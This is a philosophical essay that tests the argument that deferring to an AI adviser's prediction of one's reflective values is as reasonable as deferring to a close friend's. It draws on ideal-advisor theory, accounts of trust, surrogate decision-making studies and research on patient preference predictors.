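# A trusted friend and an AI that models a person's values: where the comparison fails

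## The argument from the close friend

People sometimes let a close friend tell them what they would think of a choice if they reflected on it well. According to the close-friend argument, deferring to an AI adviser's prediction of what a person would endorse on reflection is as reasonable as deferring to a close friend's. An AI adviser is a system that models one person's values and uses the model to tell that person what they would endorse. To defer to an adviser is to adopt its verdict because the adviser gave it, without judging the reasons oneself. Whether the argument works depends on what makes it reasonable to trust the friend, which philosophers wrote a good deal about before AI advisers existed.

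In a hypothetical case, a firm abroad has offered Maya a three-year post of the kind she has wanted since she was a student. Her widowed father, who lives twenty minutes away, is growing frail and fell twice last winter. She has two weeks to answer, and she has gone over the question so often that she no longer trusts her own judgment. In the morning she wants to go, and by the evening she is ashamed of wanting to. So she turns to Ruth, a friend of twenty years, and to an AI adviser that holds three years of her conversations. She asks each of them what she would endorse if she were fully informed and thought the matter through on an ordinary day, rather than whether she should go.

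Few people would find it odd if Maya took Ruth's word for it. The close-friend argument starts there:

1. It can be reasonable for Maya to defer to a friend such as Ruth about what she would endorse on reflection.
2. What makes this reasonable is that Ruth knows Maya's values and sees her situation clearly.
3. An AI adviser can know Maya's values, and see her situation, as well as Ruth does.
4. So it can be reasonable for Maya to defer to an AI adviser.

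Premise 1 is modest. Some philosophers object to taking moral conclusions on anyone's word, but their objection, if it succeeds, applies equally to Ruth and the AI adviser. Premise 3 is an empirical claim that can be doubted, but better systems and more data could remove that doubt, so a critic who relies on it alone may have only a temporary objection.

That leaves premise 2, where most of the dispute lies. The argument needs Ruth's knowledge and clear sight to be the whole reason it is reasonable to defer to her. If they are only part of the reason, the conclusion does not follow, because the AI adviser might match her on that part and lack the rest. Suppose Maya's brother knows her as well as Ruth does, sees the situation just as clearly, and will have their father's house to himself if she leaves. Maya would be unwise to take his word for what she would endorse. A defender can answer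 that the problem is the brother's motive to misreport what he knows, and that premise 2 always assumed an honest report. That is a fair reply, but something then has to secure the honesty. In Ruth's case it is presumably the friendship.

There is a better defence of premise 2. If Ruth were kind but didn't know Maya, she couldn't tell Maya what Maya would endorse, any more than a warm-hearted stranger could. But if Ruth were unkind and her answer were still correct, Maya would seem to lose nothing that bears on the answer. The defender concludes that friendship matters to advice only as a means to accuracy. The weakness in this defence is that it assumes the answer is correct, which Maya cannot do. She must decide whether to believe it, and Ruth's kindness, their history and other parts of their friendship may be much of her evidence.

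### What Maya would endorse on reflection

Ruth and the AI adviser both aim at Maya's reflective endorsement, meaning what she would approve of if she were well informed, thought carefully, and were free of passing moods and errors. Moral philosophers have long used similar ideas, mostly to say what is good for a person, which is a more ambitious aim than prediction.

crazy88 and a co-author, in a survey of these theories on the forum LessWrong, trace the idea from Henry Sidgwick in 1874 through John Rawls and John Harsanyi to Peter Railton in 1986. One arrives at it by repairing a simpler view, on which a thing is good for a person if she desires it. Someone who wants to drink from the glass on the table, thinking that it holds water when it holds bleach, refutes that view. Perhaps, then, a thing is good for her if she would desire it once she had full information. This fails too. A woman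 who wants to see a film has reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her already knows and has no wish to look anything up. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the case of an uneducated labourer whose informed counterpart has learned mathematics and come to love proving theorems. The counterpart's wish to spend his time on a hard problem has little bearing on what would make the labourer's life go well.

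Railton's repair was to ask what the informed counterpart would want the actual person to want, rather than what he wants for himself. On this account, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. Shemmer reformulates this slightly, so that x is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want x. A fully informed Maya has no need to ring her father's doctor, because she already knows the prognosis, but she would want the actual Maya to ring.

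In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith used similar ideas to explain what it is to have a reason to act. He tied a person's reasons to what she would desire if her beliefs and desires were immune to reasoned criticism, meaning that they were coherent, did not rest on ignorance or error, and did not reflect a failure to imagine vividly what she was choosing. This improved version of the person could serve as an example to copy or an adviser to consult, and Smith (2024) recalls in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* that he favored the adviser in the earlier book. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, called accounts like Railton's "Ideal Advisor" accounts. On this picture, Ruth is the closest thing to an ideal adviser that Maya can actually call, and the AI is a rival substitute for that ideal.

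Rosati and David Sobel both doubted that there is any such fully informed figure to stand in for. They argued, roughly, that being fully informed about a possible life requires knowing what it is like to live it. But living one life can leave a person unable to experience another as she otherwise would have. To compare the two fairly, she would have to occupy both points of view at once, and each excludes the other. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, contrasts this with choosing ice cream. Choosing liquorice over peach does not change a person's tastes, whereas choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness does, because it means cultivating some sensibilities or suppressing them. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

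Maya's choice is somewhat like this. Three years of nursing her father might make her someone who finds the career a little unfulfilling. If she spends those years abroad instead, she might become someone who sees those visits as a duty she was right to share out. Both versions of her could be well informed and sincere, and still give her different advice.

Sobel considered a way round the difficulty in which the idealised person lives each life in turn, forgets it, and recovers all the memories at the end. He thought that remembering a life from a very different standpoint may be too unlike living it to support a fair judgement, and that the process might drive the person mad. He also pointed out that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has many informed selves rather than one. An idealised self might also see how limited the actual person is and conclude that she would be better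 off dead.

Shemmer thinks the incoherence objection succeeds against Railton's view as usually stated. Norlin is less convinced, arguing that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine a fully informed adviser leads to vexing problems, not that such an adviser is impossible. Rosati's arguments also apply, in Norlin's view, only to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options. Norlin suggests Rosati might accept an account in which "full information" meant everything the person is capable of knowing. Reflective endorsement is closer to this modest version, since Maya is asking about a well-informed self, not an omniscient one.

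Defining a person's good is also different from estimating it. crazy88 and the co-author draw this distinction in defending coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. A definition has to give a clear answer in every case, whereas an estimate only has to be accurate enough. They suggest simulating several versions of the same person, each developed along a different path, and letting them vote and bargain in a kind of parliament. They think this avoids three of Sobel's four objections, but not the one about being better off dead.

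Maya's advisers also make estimates, so the objection does not defeat them. But if two well-informed versions of Maya disagree, an adviser that gives a single verdict has used some rule to settle the disagreement, and neither knowing Maya's values nor seeing her situation clearly supplies that rule. Ruth faces this problem as much as the AI adviser does, but it is a first sign that premise 2 omits something.

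Shemmer supplies a second sign by asking what standard the informed self applies when it decides what to want for the actual one. Information alone does not provide a standard. John may want his neighbour to clean their common path more often, but this wish reflects John's goals, not his neighbour's good. An informed self who wanted leisure for himself and hard labour for his actual counterpart would show only a perverse desire to see the counterpart suffer. Defenders of the theory tacitly assume that the informed self is benevolent, but they cannot write benevolence into the definition, because being benevolent towards someone means aiming at her good, which is what they set out to define. Shemmer instead proposes that the informed self must not impose on the actual person by giving advice she could not, even in principle, reasonably accept. Reasonable acceptance here means that someone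 she reasonably trusts could see the justification for the advice.

The circle is a problem for a philosopher who wants a definition, but it need not trouble Maya, who can look for an adviser that wishes her well. She should note, though, that the perfectly informed adviser, who is best placed to show that premise 2 is true, turns out to need goodwill and a link to people she trusts.

### When no outside fact can correct the prediction

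Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Suppose they are right, and one such truth is that Maya has a duty to stay near her father. An aunt who has never seen the AI adviser's model of Maya might then convince her that leaving would be wrong. If careful reflection tends to discover such truths, the aunt's argument is also evidence that the adviser mispredicted what Maya would endorse.

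Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of people's attitudes. One anti-realist view is that an answer is right for Maya because she would endorse it on reflection. On this view, the aunt's argument counts only to the extent that it would persuade a reflective Maya. Whether it would is the point in question, and there is no independent moral fact we could use to show that the prediction is bad.

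Maya can still discover other factual mistakes, such as the adviser getting her father's diagnosis wrong or missing that the post allows long visits home. A prediction can also be false on the anti-realist view, provided that there is a fact about what she would endorse (Rosati and Sobel give some reason to worry that there is not always one). But she has no independent way to check the prediction, as a driver does who finds a river where the navigation system showed a bridge. She can check it only against her own later judgement, and a confident prediction may itself shape that judgement.

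A person can also hold this view and be a realist about morality in general. Railton titled a 1986 article "Moral Realism", yet he defined a person's own, non-moral good as what her informed self would want her to want. Much of Maya's question is about her own good.

In *The Moral Problem*, Smith argued that all ideal reasoners would converge on the same basic desires. If so, other careful people's conclusions would be evidence about what Maya would conclude, which would restore the outside check. He now says the argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each reflect as well as they can and weigh the other's premises. One ends up a utilitarian and the other a contractualist. We could say which of them reasoned badly only if we already knew which desires were right, and convergence was supposed to establish that. Smith still defends moral requirements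 that bind everyone, but now tries to derive them from what it is to be an agent. He may succeed, but requirements that general seem unlikely to settle a choice between a career and a father's last years.

Others doubt that the adviser model could ever have given Smith what he wanted. Tubert's *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* defends the model against Sobel, but only as an account of reasons that are essentially connected to the agent's own motivation. She argues that the model depends too much on the actual person's psychology to yield any other kind. The wider debate continues, and *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) is among the recent criticisms. Whatever its outcome, when Maya cannot check a verdict independently, her case for accepting it has to rest on what she knows about the adviser.

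### Trust and reliance

Philosophers usually distinguish trust from reliance, which is counting on something to behave as expected. Annette Baier proposed the best-known test in 1986, which is that trust can be betrayed, while mere reliance can only be disappointed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the standard example of an alarm clock. People who rely on one may be disappointed when it breaks, but it has not betrayed them. If Maya learned that Ruth had urged her to go because Ruth wanted to rent her flat, she would feel betrayed, not just disappointed.

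Baier argued that to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill towards you, whereas mere reliance can rest on their fear, selfishness or indifferent habit. Faulkner (2017), in *The Problem of Trust*, gives the example of Kant's neighbours, who could count on him to pass the window at eight in the morning as they could count on a clock. They relied on him without trusting him, because he did not take his walk for their sake and they did not think that he did. The Stanford entry describes an employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. If they know this, they can predict his conduct, but he cannot betray them.

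Some philosophers object to explaining trust by goodwill. People seem to trust strangers to be decent without supposing that the strangers feel anything for them, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Richard Holton therefore explained trust by the truster's readiness to feel betrayed, and Russell Hardin by the trusted party's interest in keeping the relationship going. Katherine Hawley explains it by commitment. In her example, which appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, a colleague regularly brings too much lunch and I eat the leftovers. I rely on them, but I have no complaint if one day there are none. I may have a complaint if we had arranged to eat together and I had said how much I looked forward to it.

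Does the close-friend argument need trust, then, or will reliance do?

A defender can say that reliance is enough. The conclusion is only that Maya may reasonably adopt a verdict, and people reasonably accept thermometer readings and the predictions in tide tables. Faulkner, who insists on the distinction between trust and reliance, allows that reliance can be rational on weaker grounds than knowing someone to be trustworthy. Any reason to think the other party will prove reliable may be enough, whether it is their fear of sanctions, their self-interest or their friendly feeling. In earlier work he distinguished "predictive" trust, which is reliance plus a belief that the other party will come through, from "affective" trust, which includes the expectation that they ought to. On this view, Maya needs only predictive trust, so it does not matter that an AI adviser cannot betray her.

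But if only reliability matters, the comparison with a friend is irrelevant. The AI adviser would need a track record of its own, and it is hard to say what a good one would look like for predictions of reflective endorsement, especially if the anti-realist is right and there is no independent standard to check them against.

The other answer is that the argument does need trust. Maya cannot verify what Ruth tells her, and if she acts on it she will lose either the post or time with her father that she will not get back. Faulkner describes trusting as forgoing precautions and being reassured just by the thought that the other person is trustworthy, which fairly describes what Maya does when she takes Ruth's word. If premise 1 is plausible because of this kind of trust, then it must be appropriate to trust the AI adviser in the same way, or the argument shifts from trusting a friend to merely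 relying on an AI.

Karen Jones's account leaves open whether the software is the right kind of thing to trust. She held that one can trust only things with wills, and that machinery has none. But she attributed wills to firms and government bodies, and described the agents one can trust as "natural or artificial". Hawley's account suggests that even if the software makes no commitments, the company that runs it can, and Maya could then feel betrayed by the company. That would be a kind of trust, but no longer trust in something that resembles Ruth.

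Of the two answers, the one based on reliance makes the stronger case for the AI adviser because it requires less. The comparison with Ruth is still useful here, since her verdicts aren't guaranteed to be accurate either. If Maya may reasonably rely on them, certain features of Ruth and of the friendship must make them reliable, or make it safe to act on them when they are unreliable.

### Five grounds and three questions

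A ground of trust is a feature of the friend or the friendship that makes it reasonable to trust the friend's judgment. Five are likely candidates:

- Shared history: Ruth has watched Maya make hard choices for twenty years, including some that Maya never talked about.
- Reciprocity: Maya has advised Ruth in her turn, and each has let the other see where she is weak.
- A stake in the person's life: if Maya chooses badly, Ruth will have to live with some of the consequences.
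- Accountability: Maya can go back to Ruth, ask her to explain herself, and think less of her if the explanation is poor.
- Limited influence: Ruth is one voice among several in Maya's life and advises a handful of people, whereas an AI adviser may speak to Maya every day and to millions of others besides.

For each of them, we can ask whether an AI adviser lacks it, what it did in Ruth's case, and whether something other than friendship could do the same.

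People tend to skip the second question, and a ground can do more than one kind of work. It may give Ruth knowledge that she would not otherwise have, keep her honest, or correct her errors. It may also limit the damage when she is wrong, without making her more likely to be right. For example, wrong advice does less harm if Maya can weigh it against her aunt's than if it drowns out her aunt's. A single ground can do several of these jobs, and a substitute may do some but not others.

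The lack of one ground for trust does not settle much by itself. A patient can reasonably let an anaesthetist put him to sleep even though they have no history and will probably never meet again. Her training, the monitors and the hospital's power to dismiss her provide assurance that might otherwise have had to come from friendship. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that past a certain point, the more one monitors and constrains a person, the less one trusts them. These safeguards therefore support reliance more than trust. Similar safeguards can help the case for the AI adviser only if reliance is enough, and only if they can check its advice on Maya's question the way the monitors check a patient's breathing.

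The three questions are a working tool for comparing Ruth with the AI adviser. They are not a theory of trust or a standard for judging Baier or her critics.

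## Shared history and knowledge of a person's values

Suppose that eight years ago, when Maya's mother was ill, Maya flew to a conference she could have skipped. She came home cheerful and said it had gone well. More than a year after her mother died, she told her friend Ruth that she would give almost anything to have those four days back. Ruth learned what Maya valued without having to ask, by seeing her make a choice and later hearing what she thought of it.

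Friends pick up evidence like this without trying. They see how a person acts in everyday life, when she isn't describing herself to anyone. They also learn, sometimes only after years, what she came to regret. Maya has been watching Ruth as well, and knows how Ruth's earlier advice turned out and whether Ruth tends to be gloomy about other people's careers.

The AI adviser has three years of Maya's conversations, which contain far more of her own words than Ruth could recall, and the words don't fade. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, where they defend a medical version of the AI adviser. They note that human memory reconstructs the past and changes over time, while a trained model's internal representations stay fixed. They concede that this makes a model more consistent but not necessarily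 more truthful. A model can also take in the last few weeks of a person's life, when her relatives may have been out of touch.

But the adviser has almost all of this material because Maya chose to type it. She asks for help with budgets, difficult colleagues and her father's appointments, but not with their Sunday lunches, because they don't need fixing. A system that learned her values from her questions could easily infer that work matters most to her, when it is only what she most often needs help with.

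Rahimzadeh, a critic of the medical proposal, observed that many people post online only the version of their lives they want others to see. Rzepiński and colleagues objected to the proposal because people convey preferences by gesture and facial expression, which text leaves out. Earp and colleagues replied that people also present themselves selectively in ordinary conversations about future care, stressing family or religion and playing down a wish for freedom. They added that current models can learn from video and sound.

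Both replies are fair. Maya has surely posed for Ruth now and then. And if Maya gave the adviser her calendar and her phone's location history, it would have a record of how often she visits her father, regardless of what she types about those visits. An AI adviser could therefore get evidence of how a person acts when they aren't posing, but the person would give up considerable privacy. Evidence of regret is harder to collect because regret often leaves no trace until the person voices it, and the conference took place five years before the adviser's records begin.

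### Twenty verdicts, then three

Suppose Ruth has told Maya twenty times what Maya would come to think of a choice, and has been right every time. If Ruth's true error rate is p, and each prediction is an independent test of the same skill, the chance of twenty correct predictions is (1 − p)^20. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 14%, so with 95% confidence, Ruth's error rate is at most about 14%.

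An AI adviser could have the same perfect record, but the company can replace the model behind it. The name, tone and stored conversations may all stay the same while a different model turns those conversations into verdicts. If the old record no longer counts, the new model has to be judged on its own verdicts. If its first three are all right, the same calculation still allows an error rate of up to about 63%.

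The example gives Ruth an unusually long record, since few people could list twenty occasions when a friend predicted their considered view and was later proved right. Five is more realistic, and five out of five is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 45%. The predictions will also vary in difficulty, and being right about a flat or a haircut is weak evidence that Ruth would be right about a father. Maya probably relies less on the count than on having heard Ruth think aloud over the years. She would also notice if Ruth changed, because friends mostly change slowly and visibly, whereas a company can replace a model overnight without any outward sign.

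One good reply in defense of the AI adviser is that the company could test the new model on Maya's twenty earlier choices and compare its answers with what she later came to think. This works only if the company hides from the model everything she wrote after each choice, because otherwise the model could read how things turned out. With that precaution, the test would recover much of the lost record, which nobody could do with a new friend.

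The other reply is that a deployed model already has a record with many users, so Maya doesn't have to start from nothing. Suppose the adviser is right in 90% of a million scored verdicts. Chance hardly affects a sample that large, but the figure describes the average user. Perhaps the adviser is right 98% of the time for 80% of users and 58% of the time for the other 20%, whose lives or ways of writing are unusual. The average is still 90%, and Maya doesn't know which group she is in.

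Still, she can combine the pooled record with her own experience. With these invented figures, she starts with a one-in-five chance of being in the unlucky group. The chance of three right verdicts in a row is 94% in the lucky group and about 20% in the unlucky one, so after seeing them she can put her chance of being unlucky at about one in twenty. The 63% bound assumed that she knew nothing else. She can learn a good deal from three verdicts if the company measures and publishes how accuracy varies between users, but she can't make this calculation from an average alone.

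All of this assumes that someone can judge whether the verdicts are right. Researchers have tried to do this for medical decisions, and in that setting they have also tested whether being close to someone means knowing what they would choose.

### How well close relatives predict

When a patient can no longer make medical decisions, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, a relative or friend who decides for her. The surrogate is supposed to choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard that lawyers and ethicists call substituted judgment. Maya asks Ruth to do something close to this.

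Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies. In each study, researchers described medical crises to people who could still answer for themselves and asked which treatments they would want. They then asked each person's surrogate, separately, to predict the answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma for months, on a breathing machine and unlikely to wake, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops. The surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time, across 19,526 paired answers from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates in 151 scenarios.

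*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, a report on a randomised trial, gives a 95% interval of 63% to 72% for surrogates' average accuracy. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time. Surrogates were more accurate on scenarios involving the patient's current health (79%) than on those involving dementia (58%).

Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin assigned by law, and explicitly discussing the patient's wishes didn't improve accuracy either. *I Wish I Knew*, an article on older adults and their partners, describes similar findings and adds that such discussion appears only to make surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know. Surrogates therefore seem to gain more confidence than knowledge from it.

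Projection may be part of the explanation. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in romantic relationships to make hypothetical end-of-life decisions for themselves and for their partners, and to predict what their partners would decide. People tended to predict choices similar to their own. (Surrogates may also have interests of their own in the outcome, which is a separate problem.)

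Shalowitz and colleagues then compared the surrogates with a crude rule, based on surveys of what most Americans want, that used no information about the individual patient. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of leaving her able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

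The surrogates may still have known something useful. The rule gives everyone in a scenario the same answer, so it is wrong about every patient who disagrees with the majority. If 78 patients in 100 would refuse treatment and the rule predicts refusal, it is wrong about the other 22. Surrogates with the same score might be right about ten of those 22 and wrong about ten of the 78. They would be wrong about different people, which matters a great deal to someone with unusual values. Total scores can't show whether this happened.

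A defender of the AI adviser might welcome these results, since a friend who is right only two times in three is easier to match. But the results also create a problem for the close-friend argument. According to premise 2, it is reasonable to defer to Ruth because of her knowledge and clear sight. If close relatives know as little as the 68% suggests, then either deferring to them is less reasonable than people think, which makes premise 1 doubtful, or it is reasonable for some other reason, and premise 2 is false. Shalowitz and colleagues list some possible reasons. Letting the family decide respects their place in the patient's life, may comfort them at a difficult time, and seems to be what patients want.

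The surrogate studies may be a poor guide to how well Ruth can predict Maya's choices. More than nine in ten of the scenarios concerned treatment to save or sustain life, and a typical surrogate has never seen the patient face anything like that, whereas Ruth has seen Maya choose between work and family before. Surrogates were also better at predicting choices closer to the life they knew (79% against 58%). This objection is plausible, but it assumes that friends are good at everyday predictions, which the studies don't test. The studies do show that people can be close for decades and still be poor at some predictions about each other.

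### Predicting from a patient's own words

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed turning the crude rule into a proper tool, the Patient Preference Predictor. It would use a large survey to link treatment preferences with characteristics such as age and gender, then use a patient's characteristics to predict what she would want. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction would fail to respect the patient, because it would rest on what similar people want rather than on her own values or reasons.

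Earp and colleagues first proposed the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. The P4 would be a large language model fine-tuned on text by or about one patient, which means it would be trained further so that its output reflects that text. The training data would start with medical records and answers to health questionnaires, and could also include emails, blog posts, social media activity and even purchase histories. Developers could give more weight to the most relevant sources by training the model on them more times.

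Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman who is in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The older predictor might show that most women like her would refuse it. A P4 might infer from her own writing that she would likely want it. It would also estimate how strongly she held that preference and how much she would want her family to decide for her.

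A P4 would be an AI adviser for people who can no longer ask for advice. As of early 2026, its proposers had not finished a prototype. The nearest thing to one came from a group that included two of their critics, Starke and Jox. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), published in NEJM AI, used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European study of ageing to predict only whether a person would want resuscitation if her heart and breathing stopped. The group used different machine-learning methods from those planned for the P4. They trained one model on demographic data, another on information likely to be in a medical record, and a third on richer information about the person's preferences.

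Accuracy reached 70.6% on people whose answers the researchers had held back from training. That is within the 63–72% interval for surrogates, so the figure alone doesn't show that the models are better. All three models did beat the participants' own partners, which is a more direct comparison. This result supports the claim that models can predict people's answers. It less clearly supports premise 3, that an AI adviser can know Maya's values, because the demographic model also beat the partners and had no information about anyone's values.

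*Patient preference predictors revisited* describes a "race" towards ever more personal predictors, driven by the hypothesis that finer data and AI methods will bring predictions closer to what patients want. The close-friend argument depends on the same hypothesis when it appeals to the AI adviser having more data than a friend. The evidence so far only partly supports this hypothesis. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng found that GPT-4 predicted people's choices between hypothetical treatments about 70% of the time. In an experiment that varied the number of sample questions, accuracy rose from 53% with five to 64% with ten, and then levelled off. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a newer model might get more out of the same answers. But if ten answers of one kind already provide most of the information such answers can, adding many more won't improve predictions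 much.

Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues point out in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* that the models' earlier accuracy of about 70% was for average choices, after training on data in which preferences were much alike. It remained unclear whether the models could also predict how individuals differ. An adviser could predict average choices well and still fail a user like Maya.

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*. They asked 15 people in four workshops to train an AI agent to act as their proxy in decisions about resuscitation. The participants then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness with the family divided, and agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* gives the same figure for an early prototype that its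 developers are now extending.

The gap between the agent's 86.7% and the surrogates' 68% doesn't show that the agent knows people better. The agent's figure comes from at most 75 decisions, by 15 people across five scenarios, and the participants stated their preferences in the same session. A surrogate works from memory, often from years earlier. The workshops were also designed to find out what role people would want such an agent to play, and measuring accuracy was not their main purpose. They suggest that a model can apply recently stated preferences to similar cases, which is useful but falls short of knowing a person's values.

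Defenders of the P4 rely most on a 2024 experiment by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind. An AI interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each about their lives, from childhood memories to views on immigration. The researchers gave a language model each transcript and had it answer a long social survey as that person would. They also had the participants take the survey twice, two weeks apart, because people do not always repeat their own answers. Earp and colleagues report that the model matched the participants' answers about 85% as well as the participants matched their own.

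This is impressive, but the 85% is the simulation's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. If people repeat 80% of their answers after two weeks, a simulation that scores 85% on this measure matches 68% of their original answers. Earp and colleagues explain the measure correctly, but then compare it with a raw percentage when they suggest that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most surrogates manage. Adjusting for consistency is reasonable, since no adviser can be expected to predict answers that people change themselves. But a fair comparison would need the same adjustment to the surrogates' figures, which would raise them.

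### Unhelpful or unnecessary

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, doubts that the interview experiment supports the P4 at all. The researchers put each transcript directly into the model's prompt, whereas a P4 would be fine-tuned on a large amount of old text. She expects fine-tuning to do worse and doubts that years of a person's writing would fit in a prompt. These objections apply to one way of building an adviser. Maya's adviser could instead search her stored conversations and read the relevant ones before answering.

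Her main argument is a dilemma. Either the patient's digital records contain evidence of what she would want in this case, or they don't. If they do, the family and doctors should look at that evidence directly, and the P4 is unnecessary. The P4 is also worse than the original evidence, because fine-tuning strips out the context. An angry message and a considered one become similar strings of text, and the model has no record of who was listening to a remark or whether it was a joke.

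If the records contain no such evidence, the model still produces an answer, using patterns from its general training data. Marchegiani imagines a model that has learned a correlation between ordering Chinese food, watching horror films and refusing life support. It might predict that a patient with those habits would refuse life support. The prediction might be right, but it would be based on what other people want, which the P4's designers set out to avoid. The answer might also be written in the patient's own style, which her family could take as a sign that it reflects her values.

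She proposes a search tool instead. It would find the patient's relevant statements and show them word for word, with the date, source and context, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. The family and doctors would then decide what the statements mean.

The second half of the dilemma seems right, and it applies to any adviser that gives a verdict without showing how much of it came from the person. The first half is less convincing. Evidence about values often lies in a pattern, and no single remark settles anything. Ruth's view of Maya rests on twenty years of such evidence, much of it too slight to quote. If everything Ruth knows were on record and Maya could look at it herself, Ruth would be unnecessary too by Marchegiani's reasoning. But part of an adviser's work is to put the evidence together. Maya has direct access to her own life and still wants to know what Ruth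 makes of it.

Marchegiani can reply that people, not a model, should do this work, and that may be sensible for a patient's family. The two positions are also closer than they seem. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 that supports its prediction by citing a 1990 email in which the patient wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to live like that. The family could look up the email and judge how much it counts. Checkable sources would answer much of the complaint about lost context, though a model can cite a real email without having based its prediction on it.

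### Values and surface preferences

Even if the adviser draws on Maya's own records, it could learn the wrong thing from them. Suppose she has changed jobs twice in the past three years, each time taking the post that was both more prestigious and closer to her father. A love of advancement and a wish to stay near him would explain these choices equally well. With the post abroad, the two motives conflict for the first time.

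*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a test with this structure. It distinguishes deep values, which people want to have on reflection, from shallow preferences, which they simply happen to have. This idea of deep values is close to reflective endorsement. The deep values include duties such as fidelity and avoiding harm, and the shallow preferences include a liking for formal language.

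A language model first reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by a fictional user. The user might always prefer an option that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The model then has to predict the user's choice when the language styles are swapped, so that the option that avoids harm is informal and the one that promotes justice is formal. Its prediction shows whether it followed the value (avoiding harm) or the surface feature (formal language). The test covers 400 combinations of values, preferences and settings, with 12,000 questions in all.

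Across nine models, the predictions followed the deeper value only 30% of the time on average, and every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the deeper value helped somewhat, but they still scored below chance.

The examples alone support both readings equally, so a model that followed the surface feature made no logical error. Its prediction counts as a mistake only because people usually care more about avoiding harm than about formality. The researchers checked whether human raters could tell the deep values from the shallow preferences, and the raters mostly could. But a person choosing between two software tools may care more about tone, and the study had no real user whose later choices could settle the matter. The result shows that these models tended to favour surface features when the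 evidence was balanced, but not that a 2026 adviser with three years of Maya's conversations would do the same.

Whatever the scores, the design also shows that more data does not necessarily help. If formal language goes with avoiding harm in every example, forty examples separate the two no better than five. A case where only one of them is present would help more. Shared history is valuable here because it is varied. Ruth has seen Maya with and without money, before and after her mother's death, and choosing between work and family when the two conflicted. The regret about the conference is one data point, but it bears on the post abroad more directly than the two recent job changes do.

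An adviser could make up for some of this by asking Maya about cases that separate the two explanations, such as whether she would take a better job if it meant moving three hours away, or a worse one on her father's street. Her answers would be only stated choices, but they would bear on which explanation is right. She could also change what she tells a copy of the adviser about her values and see whether its verdict changes, a test she can't run on Ruth. She should look at the verdict itself, not at what the adviser reports about it, because a model could report that a patient's values influenced its recommendation and still recommend the same treatment to everyone. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a study of clinical language models, uses a prompt that has the model rate how aggressive its recommended treatment is and separately state whether the patient's values influenced the recommendation.

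### No answer key

All the accuracy figures above measure how well a prediction matched what a person said or chose, or what a fictional user's pattern of choices implied. Whether an adviser should predict these things is a separate question. Schwan raised it about the P4, asking whether the P4 should predict the choice a patient would actually make if she were able to, or the choice that best fits her values and fundamental commitments.

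Earp and colleagues think the model should aim for what fits the patient's values, rather than what the patient would have chosen. Their example is a patient with a morbid fear of needles who would have refused intravenous medication. They argue that doctors should not withhold the drug for that reason, since the refusal would have come from the fear and not from anything the patient valued. In most cases the patient's values and likely choice agree, but they differ when fear, weakness of will or a passing mood would drive the choice.

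This is the right answer for Maya too, who asked what she would endorse on reflection, not what she would do this evening. But it changes what the figures mean. The usual scoring compares a prediction with the patient's own answer, so in the needle case it would mark "refuse" as correct and a prediction that discounted the fear as wrong. If people's stated choices matched their deeper values in 90 cases out of 100, a predictor that tracked those values perfectly would score 90%, while one that reproduced the effects of every fear and mood would score 100%. A system could therefore become a worse adviser as its score improved. Nobody can correct the scores for this, because nobody knows how often people's choices match their values.

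Predictions of a person's values should be tested against what that person would endorse on reflection, but researchers have no record of that. Earp and colleagues explain that even what an incapacitated patient would have chosen, which is easier to establish, is hard to check. There may be no record of what she wanted, and she can't confirm a guess now. She may die without ever being able to, and if she recovers, her answer may differ from the one she would have given before, because serious illness can change what a person cares about. They recommend putting hypothetical scenarios to people who can still answer and comparing methods with each other, but they acknowledge that this doesn't solve the underlying problem.

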